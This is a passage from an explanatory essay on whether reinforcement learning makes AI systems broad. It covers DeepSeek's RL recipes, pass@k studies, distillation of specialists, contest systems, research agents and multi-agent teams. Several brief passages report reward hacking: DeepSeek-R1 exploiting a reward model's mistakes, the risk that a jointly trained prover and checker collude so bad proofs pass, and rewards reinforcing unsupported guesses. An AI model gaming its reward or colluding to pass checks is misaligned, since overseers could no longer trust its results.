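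Sutton founded the other company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they set out what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. On this view, training in a simulator and then freezing the weights, as XLand does, can't be enough, however many tasks the simulator generates. Sutton and Javed want agents that never stop learning, and they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

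Their plan depends on overcoming catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton calls "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. A cure would matter for Drexler's question because Sestini and colleagues cite the risk of forgetting as one reason to split a character's behaviour among several networks. Without that risk, a studio could correct one behaviour in a large network and worry less about the others, though it would still have to test them. Oak Lab says it aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts. Neither company appears to have published results from a trained general agent.

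## Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

The broadest AI systems of 2026 were language models that developers first pretrained and then trained further, partly by RL. Whether these systems are evidence for a link between RL and breadth depends on which stage of training made them broad.

### Breadth before any reward

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its methods in some detail, has reported how well its models perform before RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash with 284 billion weights and Pro with 1.6 trillion. Each learned to predict text from at least 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. After pretraining alone, Pro scored 90.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in dozens of academic subjects, and 93.1% on a similar test in Chinese. It solved 64.5% of the problems in a competition mathematics test and 76.8% of the tasks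 in a test of short programs.

Pretraining on a larger scale also produced wider knowledge. Flash and Pro were pretrained on similar amounts of text, but on a set of short factual questions, the base version of Pro (the model straight after pretraining) got 55.2% right and the base version of Flash got 30.1%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper on the previous generation, had attributed that model's narrower knowledge of the world to less computation in training.

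A base model has broad abilities but is awkward to use. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further with supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked examples) and RL.

### One update, step by step

RL with verifiable rewards works on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers or programming tasks with test cases. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

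The model first writes 16 solutions to the same question, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities. A program then checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for laying out its answer in the required format.) Next, the training procedure compares each reward *r*<sub>i</sub> with the rest of the group:

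$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of solutions and *A*<sub>i</sub> is the advantage of solution *i*. If four of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more.

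Finally, the procedure adjusts the weights to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Bigl(\min\bigl(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Bigr)\right]$$

where ρ<sub>i</sub> is the solution's new probability divided by its old one. Right solutions become more probable and wrong ones less so. The clip removes any benefit from raising a right solution's probability beyond 1 + ε times its old value, and the last term penalises the model for moving far from a reference copy of itself.

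If all 16 solutions are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups contain no correct solution. This kind of RL therefore depends on the model already succeeding sometimes.

R1-Zero's training repeated this update 10,400 times, with 32 questions each time, and about 5.3 million solutions were graded in total. This is why the model could learn at most about 5.3 million bits from the rewards.

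### What the rewards changed in DeepSeek-R1

During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of either.

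But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at tasks such as following detailed instructions. To make the finished product, R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it in four stages. Developers first fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied RL to reasoning problems. Next they fine-tuned it on a mixture of the model's own best solutions and other material, about 800,000 examples in all according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The last stage was a second round of RL, in which some rewards came from models trained to score helpfulness and safety. Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. All scores in the table are percentages.

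| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | After reasoning RL | After 800,000 examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
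| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred replies) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Reasoning RL added 15 points in mathematics and almost nothing in following instructions. The second round of RL began rewarding preferred replies and added 25 points on them. RL thus improved very different skills, but mostly the ones developers had found a way to reward. Academic knowledge hardly changed at any stage. Factual recall fell after the first examples and mostly recovered during reasoning RL, although the rewards did not target it. The model received no new facts in that stage, so it had probably become better at retrieving what it had learned in pretraining.

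The need for a reward also limits how widely RL can be applied. Guo and colleagues had no reliable checker for writing, and R1 learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes when they trained it against one for a long time. So they used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round. Drexler had asked what reward could train one system for conversation, driving and research. DeepSeek used several kinds of reward instead of a single one, and relied on pretraining and imitation where rewards were weak.

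### New abilities or latent ones

R1-Zero's base model already got 15.6% of the AIME problems right per attempt, so RL might have taught it new mathematics or only made it use what it knew more consistently. Researchers have tried to distinguish these by giving the models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

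$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. To score a whole test, researchers average this chance over the problems. The ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The RL model scores higher with one attempt per problem (45% to 2%), but the base model scores higher with 256 (99% to 50%).

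*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The study compared base models of up to 32 billion weights with versions trained by RL. The RL models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

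Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success on hard problems. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics test. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what RL can achieve. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 could solve problems that its base model could not.

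Even if they are right, RL makes a large practical difference. A base model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Their conclusion also rests on fairly short training runs, and longer runs have given different results. Researchers on ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) summarises that work and reports that the small model rivalled larger ones on some tests.

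The choice of training problems also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the usual method cannot push past the base model's limit because the problems that most need new reasoning never produce a reward. It proposes a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that the model works up to harder ones. Developers commonly leave out the problems that a model never solves. For one set of agent tasks, for example, DeepSeek kept only those that V3.2 had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

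### Combining skills the model already has

Part of the disagreement comes from treating an ability as a single thing. A model may be able to do every step of a task but never put the steps together. RL could then give it a new ability just by training it to combine steps it can already do.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tests this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle that required the pattern A/B + C or any four-number pattern built from it. The base model could write these patterns but very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them. Through RL on the remaining puzzles, the model learned to use them, first the three-number pattern and then the longer ones.

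*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares the effect of RL on two models. The first had learned the component skills separately, and after RL it outperformed the original even when both had hundreds of attempts. The second had learned to reproduce the combined task directly, and without RL it caught up with its RL-trained version within 32 attempts. RL therefore taught the first model a new combination of skills, but only made the second more reliable at one it already had.

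*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result on chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer fed into the next. When fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. When it had included only single problems, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each problem separately. The absence of easy chains may explain the lack of improvement, as it does in Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof.

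*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that a change in how often the model uses its existing solutions cannot explain all the gains. But it cites an experiment in which RL mostly made the model more reliable at carrying out solutions it could already plan. Poor planning still limited the model's performance on less familiar problems.

### Changing course at a few points

Two experiments from October 2026 examined more closely what changes inside the solutions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per test problem and found both patterns from the earlier dispute. Most often, the RL model did better than the base model with one attempt and worse with 1,024. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the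 base Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

They also sorted the Qwen solutions by strategy. Over 16 attempts at a question, the base model used 3.24 different strategies on average and the RL model used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's solutions used a strategy that the base model never used in its 16 attempts at that question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the RL model used the faster binary search in 11 of 16 attempts. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

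Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical account in which RL invents no strategies at all. In an idealised model, training keeps the strategies that the training problems favour most, drops the rest, and preserves the base model's relative preferences among the survivors. If *M* is the set of strategies that work on a new problem and *S* is the set that training favours there, the chance of choosing one that works becomes

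$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(M)=\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where π<sub>0</sub> gives the base model's probabilities. Suppose the base model tries exhaustive search 60% of the time, algebra 30% and working backwards 10%, and training favours the last two equally. Their shares become 75% and 25%. A new problem that only working backwards can solve is now two and a half times as likely to get the right approach. A problem that needs exhaustive search gets it with probability zero.

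By this account, even a better score on 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. If training raises the probability that a model uses a working strategy from 0.05% to 0.125% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 40% to 72%. An increase in this measure, called pass@k for k attempts, therefore can't show whether the strategy was absent before training or just very rare.

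In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of RL without training the base model. On 120 AIME problems, RL had raised the score of a model with four billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but at every step they compared its most likely next token with the RL model's and used the RL model's token where the two differed. These replacements made up about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

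The RL model usually began with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the improvement. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" later on did not reproduce the rest. Another method exaggerated the differences in probability between the base model's solutions, so that a solution twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This also failed to reproduce the rest, helping somewhat on an easier test but giving no consistent gain on AIME problems.

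The base model could therefore do most of the work but made poor choices at a few points, and RL improved those choices by doing more than increasing the model's confidence. The small share of inserted tokens understates their effect, because each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards. The insertions nearly doubled the length of its solutions. On the question of breadth, the experiment suggests that much of the competence was in place before RL, at least in a small model working on mathematics.

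### Effects outside the training domain

If RL produced broad ability, training on one subject should improve performance on others. Cheng and colleagues trained models with RL on mathematics alone, then tested them on programming, knowledge, planning and general tasks. Mathematics scores improved every time, but other scores varied. Qwen and Gemma trained on the same problems, but on many of the other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve all its other results.

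Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics did more damage than RL. After training on 40,000 worked solutions, Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse in many areas, though it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Cheng and colleagues argue that RL does less damage because it strengthens any strategy that reaches the right answer, including those the model already prefers, while fine-tuning strengthens only the strategy in the example and can displace the others. The comparison may exaggerate Gemma's losses, because the worked solutions came from a larger Qwen model, whose outputs were closer to those of the Qwen model being tested.

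Training on varied tasks seems to transfer better than training on a single subject. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained on tens of thousands of programming and web search tasks, and on 4,417 more in 1,827 artificial environments, where it had to use unfamiliar tools for jobs such as planning a trip. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model improved on tests whose environments and tools had not appeared in its RL training. Similarly, agents in Procgen and XLand generalised about as far as their training tasks varied. In DeepSeek-V3.2's training, too, people built the variety into the tasks or had other AI models build it.

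Drexler expected little transfer between unlike skills, and these experiments partly support him. RL on one subject often improves performance on others, but not reliably, and it sometimes makes performance worse. These results fit better with RL making an already broad system better at some tasks and worse at others. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that RL turns a narrow system into a broad one.

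### Specialists merged into one model

Developers can apply RL to many subjects by mixing all the tasks together, training on one subject after another, or training separate models and combining them. According to *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), mixing tasks may produce competing updates that have to be reconciled, and training in sequence makes the result depend on the order. But Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming together, and its performance on both improved steadily.

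DeepSeek has moved towards separate training. For V3.2, it made copies of one base model and trained each by RL in a different domain, including mathematics, programming, logic and web search. These specialists generated training examples for a single new model, which performed only slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's domain. A round of mixed RL then removed the difference.

For V4, the company replaced the mixed RL with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The new model, known as the student, writes an answer itself. The specialist for that subject then supplies its own probabilities for every token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them by reducing

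$$L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the student, π<sub>E<sub>i</sub></sub> is specialist *i*, *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight given to that specialist, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The student receives guidance on each token, whereas the usual RL reward arrives once per answer. *DeepSeek-V4* presents this as a way around the loss of performance that mixed RL often causes.

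DeepMind used much the same remedy in 2015, when it combined specialists in Atari games. Other developers of language models now use it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model built from seven specialists, and *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes a general method in which the student is no larger than any of its teachers. The MNN-Pocket developers combined four specialists in a very small model. The appeal of this approach suggests that Liao and colleagues are wrong to argue that unlike tasks always force a shared network into a poor compromise.

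Distillation combines skills well, but a student model learns only skills that at least one of its teachers has. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that imitating a strong reasoning model worked very well for smaller models, but that surpassing the teacher required large-scale RL. In these recipes, RL improves each specialist model, and distillation combines the improvements in one network.

This division of labour has some of the advantages that Drexler expected from separate components. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that Beam combines one expert in agent tasks with another in helpful and safe conversation, and that its developers could train and evaluate each expert independently. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how to calculate the merged weights directly when the specialists share a base model, so that adding another specialist requires no retraining.

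But the separation disappears before anyone uses the product. The finished model has no mathematics component that an engineer could remove, and testing the mathematics specialist gives only indirect evidence about the finished model. Each specialist also started as a copy of the same broad base model, so none was narrow to begin with. Drexler expected the divisions to remain in the finished system because they would be efficient. In these recipes, it proved efficient to divide the training and then deliver a single model.

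DeepSeek says it had V4 take over some chat-service jobs that a separate small model usually handles, to save time and avoid maintaining a second model. The jobs are deciding whether a question needs a web search, writing the search terms and titling the conversation. A separate model has to read the whole conversation again, while V4 reuses the computation from its first reading. This supports Shah's expectation of integration, but the jobs are closely related, so it is little evidence on whether driving and conversation belong in one system.

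### Returns on more computing power

Developers are spending more on RL, so it matters how the returns grow. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, mainly on mathematics problems with a model of eight billion weights. They found that the success rate *R*<sub>C</sub> after an amount of computing *C* follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

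*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount of computing needed to reach half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 2, close to one of the paper's fitted values, doubling the computing from the halfway point gives 80% of the possible gain, and doubling it again gives 94%. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run accurately predicted the second half.

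The ceiling depended strongly on the model that RL started from. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Allowing longer solutions also raised the ceiling, and in one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A run can therefore level off before its base model has reached its limit.

These curves mostly measure success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they show how much RL can improve a skill. Cheng and colleagues found that similar curves predicted later progress less reliably for some tasks and training mixtures than for others. In all these experiments, RL improves the skills of a broad system and can extend it to new work, such as using unfamiliar tools. None of the experiments shows RL producing that breadth by itself, because every model was already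 broad before RL began.

Published figures suggest that RL is taking up a growing share of training. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining, and DeepSeek reported more than 10% for V3.2. Khatri and colleagues also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL computing between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. R1-Zero's AIME score shows that a small share can have a large effect, so RL's share of computing is a poor guide to what each stage contributed.

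Pretraining and RL are also becoming harder to separate. DeepSeek added data from agent tasks to the later part of V4's pretraining, and when such data comes from models trained by RL, some of the effects of that RL carry over to the next base model. To separate the effects of the two stages more cleanly, researchers could apply the same RL to several base models of equal size, each pretrained on a different range of text, and compare how many kinds of tasks each model could do before and after.

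## The same task built both ways

Drexler and Shah disagreed about which design would do a given job better, and engineers have since tried both designs on several jobs. Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the design. The later system usually also had a newer model, more computing power or fresher data, so a higher score may have little to do with the design.

### Programming contests

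The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, sets six programming problems worth 100 points each. The organisers split each problem into subtasks, which are versions of varying difficulty worth part of the points. A contestant may submit at most 50 solutions per problem.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two ways of competing under these rules. The first system, o1-ioi, began as o1, a general reasoning model, and received further RL on programming. Engineers then designed a strategy for the contest. Their software split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 solutions to each. The model also wrote programs that generated test inputs, and the software grouped together solutions that gave the same outputs. It ranked the groups using a learned score and penalties that the engineers had tuned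 on earlier contests. It then submitted the top-ranked solutions, starting with the hardest subtask.

The second system, o3, was trained with more RL and had no such strategy. It received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 solutions to it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The table also gives ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, where higher is better.

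| System | Method of choosing solutions | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | None on Codeforces, random at the IOI | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | None on Codeforces, most computation at the IOI | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. With the strategy, o1-ioi scored 57 points more than it would have by choosing at random. o3 used a much simpler rule and scored 183 points more than o1-ioi. o3 had also learned part of the strategy by itself. When it could not easily tell whether a fast program was right, it often wrote a slow one that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' outputs.

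This is a well-documented case of RL replacing hand-designed structure, but o3 also had more training and newer data, and OpenAI ran it after the event, whereas o1-ioi competed live. The paper gives no result for o3 with the hand-designed strategy, so we can't tell whether the strategy would still have helped. The strategy was also not very good. When OpenAI raised the submission limit to 10,000 per problem, o1-ioi scored 362, so it had written solutions good enough for gold that the software had failed to pick out.

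OpenAI relied on less hand-designed structure in 2025. Its entry in that year's IOI used several general-purpose models, none of them trained for the contest, and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, The Decoder reported. A strategy still chose which solutions to submit, according to Swisher Post's *OpenAI scores gold in one of the world’s top programming competitions*. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams, OpenAI's system chose its own submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). It solved all 12 problems, 11 of them at the first attempt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, The Decoder noted. A group of models is still a kind of structure, though, and OpenAI disclosed little about how it combined them.

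Researchers returned to hand-designed strategies with models that anyone can download, and here the evidence is cleaner. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had one model, gpt-oss-120b, write 5,000 solutions to every subtask of the 2025 IOI. They then varied only how they chose 50 per problem. Random choice scored 300 points. Choosing the solutions with the longest reasoning, which is close to the rule used with o3, scored 277. Their full method grouped solutions by their outputs and held a tournament between the groups, with the same model as judge. This hand-designed method scored 447, which was 147 points more than random choice and above the gold threshold of 438. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a gold score of 439 on the same contest from a smaller model, again with a loop of generating, selecting and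 submitting.

In a later experiment, some of the same researchers measured the gains from training and then from added structure. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, started with a small model that scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI with a single attempt. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model raised the score to 280, and RL raised it to 291. Adding a hand-designed loop then raised it to 468. In each of the loop's five rounds, the model writes up to 200 candidate solutions, the software submits ten that differ from one another, and the model receives their scores before writing the next batch.

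The loop's 177 points are less impressive than they look, because the number of attempts also changed. Without the loop, the trained model scored 461 when given 200 attempts and no limit on submissions. Much of the loop's contribution is to get the benefit of many attempts with only 50 submissions. RL added only 11 points, so the model's own skill came mostly from imitation. Ficek and colleagues suggest that RL gave the model little to learn from, partly because attempts of up to 255,000 tokens were graded only as pass or fail.

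Ficek and colleagues' larger model gained more from the loop than their small one. It rose from 344 points after the first round to 502 after the fifth, while the small one rose from 361 to 468. If stronger models need less structure, the larger model should have gained less. But on the ICPC problems, where the judge returns only a pass or a fail, the small model gained slightly more, so the pattern may depend on how much information the feedback gives.

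For the 2026 IOI, the researchers adapted the larger model and the loop to the contest. In an unofficial run under the contest's time and submission limits, the system scored 535 out of 600, compared with 498 for the best human contestant. Even this loop leaves more to the model than the older ones did. The engineers behind o1-ioi and Samadi and colleagues split problems into subtasks by hand. The newer software gives the model the whole problem and lets it select which subtasks to attempt, and it needs far fewer attempts as a result.

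### From Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind used two specialised systems. AlphaProof had learned by RL to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a separate program for geometric deduction. People first translated the problems into formal language. Together, the systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, and took up to three days on some of them.

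A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems within the contestants' two sessions of four and a half hours. This single general model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without the translators, the deduction program, the proof checker or any other tools. Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation at test time, and contrasted this with narrow, task-specific methods.

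The two results are not a controlled comparison, because the problems were different and the second model was a year newer and began from broad pretraining. The standard of proof also differed, since Lean verified AlphaProof's work and former medallists graded OpenAI's. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said in July 2026 that their models had earned full marks at that year's Olympiad, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad (2026).

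The proof checker came back into use when the mathematics became harder. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's general model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was too long for anyone to referee by reading. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the community certified it the next day.

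The checker's verdict is useful because the checker is separate from the prover. If developers trained the two together for a shared reward, the pair could earn it by having the checker accept bad proofs. DeepSeek met a milder form of this problem when R1 learned to exploit the mistakes of a reward model. Lean's rules stay the same however persuasive a proof looks. This arrangement is close to the one Drexler recommended, in which people can test the output of an opaque part. But the opaque part here is a broad language model, and Drexler expected parts with focused skills.

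### Research agents

Two surveys written a month apart in 2025 describe opposite trends in agents that investigate a question and write a report. In *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) see a shift from pipelines to "model-native" agents. In a pipeline, hand-written logic decides when the language model plans, when it searches and what it remembers. In a model-native agent, the model makes these decisions itself, and training improves these decisions together. Google's first Deep Research product used an engineered pipeline to manage its rounds of searching and the final report. OpenAI responded with an agent fine-tuned from o3 to run the whole investigation.

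Sang and colleagues say the trained agents search more deeply and work more consistently over long investigations. The two products also had different underlying models, which may explain part of the difference. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have also moved away from pipelines. Early ones combined a general model with separate tools for detecting objects and reading text. UI-TARS, a later agent, predicts clicks and keystrokes directly from the screen. It learned from recorded examples, and some of its successors also use RL.

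In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a move from single agents to hierarchies. A planner breaks the question down and reflects on progress, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it, and executors search the web or run code. Engineers can replace an executor with a better one and see in the logs which component did what. Li and colleagues found that training such a hierarchy end to end "remains impractical". Most researchers train only the planner, connected directly to a few basic tools.

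Suppose an investigation reaches the wrong answer because a search component missed the crucial document. If every component is learning from the final result, training discourages the planner's sensible plan along with the failed search. The other components also change between attempts, so the same plan may produce a different result next time. When the planner is trained with fixed tools, the reward depends more on what the planner did. Attempts are also shorter and vary less, which makes the RL training signal less noisy. Li and colleagues expect developers to put the trained planner back into the hierarchy afterwards, where the other parts remain replaceable.

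The surveys disagree less than they appear to. Sang and colleagues describe a trend that supports Shah, in which RL trains one model to plan, decide when to search and reflect on results, tasks that separate scripts used to handle. Developers still arrange other agents and tools around this model, much as Drexler predicted when he described RL as a way to produce managerial skills. Scarce rewards may keep the trained part from growing much further. A program can check whether an answer matches a known fact, but not whether a long report is insightful, and Sang and colleagues warn that rewarding answers only for being correct can reinforce lucky guesses that the evidence doesn't support.

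To test how replaceable the parts are in practice, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, gave standard interfaces to the memory, reasoning and reflection components of simulated robots and couriers, then swapped them. In a simulated delivery job, a memory component called MemoryBank raised the hourly profit of an agent that alternated reasoning with action from 8.54 to 30.67. Memory brought smaller and less predictable gains to an agent that reasoned step by step before acting. Less selective memory components could even hurt performance by supplying stale information.

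Chen and colleagues also found that models trained by RL worked best when trained with the scaffold they would later use, which is the ordinary software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. So although a standard interface lets an engineer replace one part without rewriting the others, the others may perform worse with the new part. This weakens one of the usual arguments for structured systems, though an engineer can at least measure the loss in performance and restore the old part.

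### One agent or a team

Developers can also divide a job among several models, or several copies of one model, and combine the results, which is called orchestration. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the investigation and assigns other agents to search in parallel. On the company's internal test of research questions, the system did 90.2% better than a single agent using the lead agent's model. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from the division of labour.

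Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed most of that advantage by giving single agents and teams the same tools and instructions, and matched computing budgets. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in four types of team. In one type of team, the agents worked independently and the software merged their answers. In the others, they reported to a lead agent, debated with one another, or did both. The changes in the table are relative, so a rise of 80.8% in financial analysis means the success rate went from 34.9% to 63.1%.

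| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%. Teams clearly outperformed single agents only in financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while others followed the news or assessed operations. Minecraft planning does not divide this way. A single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent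 could already see the inventory. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The results in the table mostly fit this estimate. The best team beat the single agent on all three tasks below that level and lost on two of the three above it, with office tasks as the exception. If the threshold holds, better models will remove the advantage of teams on one task after another, as the moving-frontier prediction implies. But there are only six tasks, and the gain on command-line tasks is tiny. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems each. With eight models, the difference between the best team and a single agent at fixing software is about two attempts out of 160.

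Teams may still help to catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate from records of the agents' work that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a lead agent limited this to 4.4. The effect was much smaller in the final results, where error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.

This experiment has a serious limitation as a test of Drexler's argument. Every team member was a general-purpose language model with fixed weights, and nobody trained them to work together or to specialise. The experiment therefore tests whether generalists should share a job. A collection of services would have members with different training and different limits, and might do better or worse.

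Many agents have to deal with a person while they work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers had derived their principles for scaling agents without a user in the loop. It concludes that anyone who proposes a team of agents for such work should first have to show that the team does better than a single agent.

### Driving

Self-driving cars have the longest history of both designs. Their modular stacks resemble the delivery robot's chain of components, with an added stage that predicts where other road users will go. Planning often has three levels, one each for choosing a route, a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and an exact path.

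Mixed designs fall between these stacks and end-to-end networks. CaRINA, a research system from 2023, has separate components for perception and control and a learned planner between them. A 2019 planner from Uber instead trains one network to detect vehicles, predict their motion and choose a path, by reducing the combined error

$$L=L_{\text{perception}}+\beta L_{\text{planning}}$$

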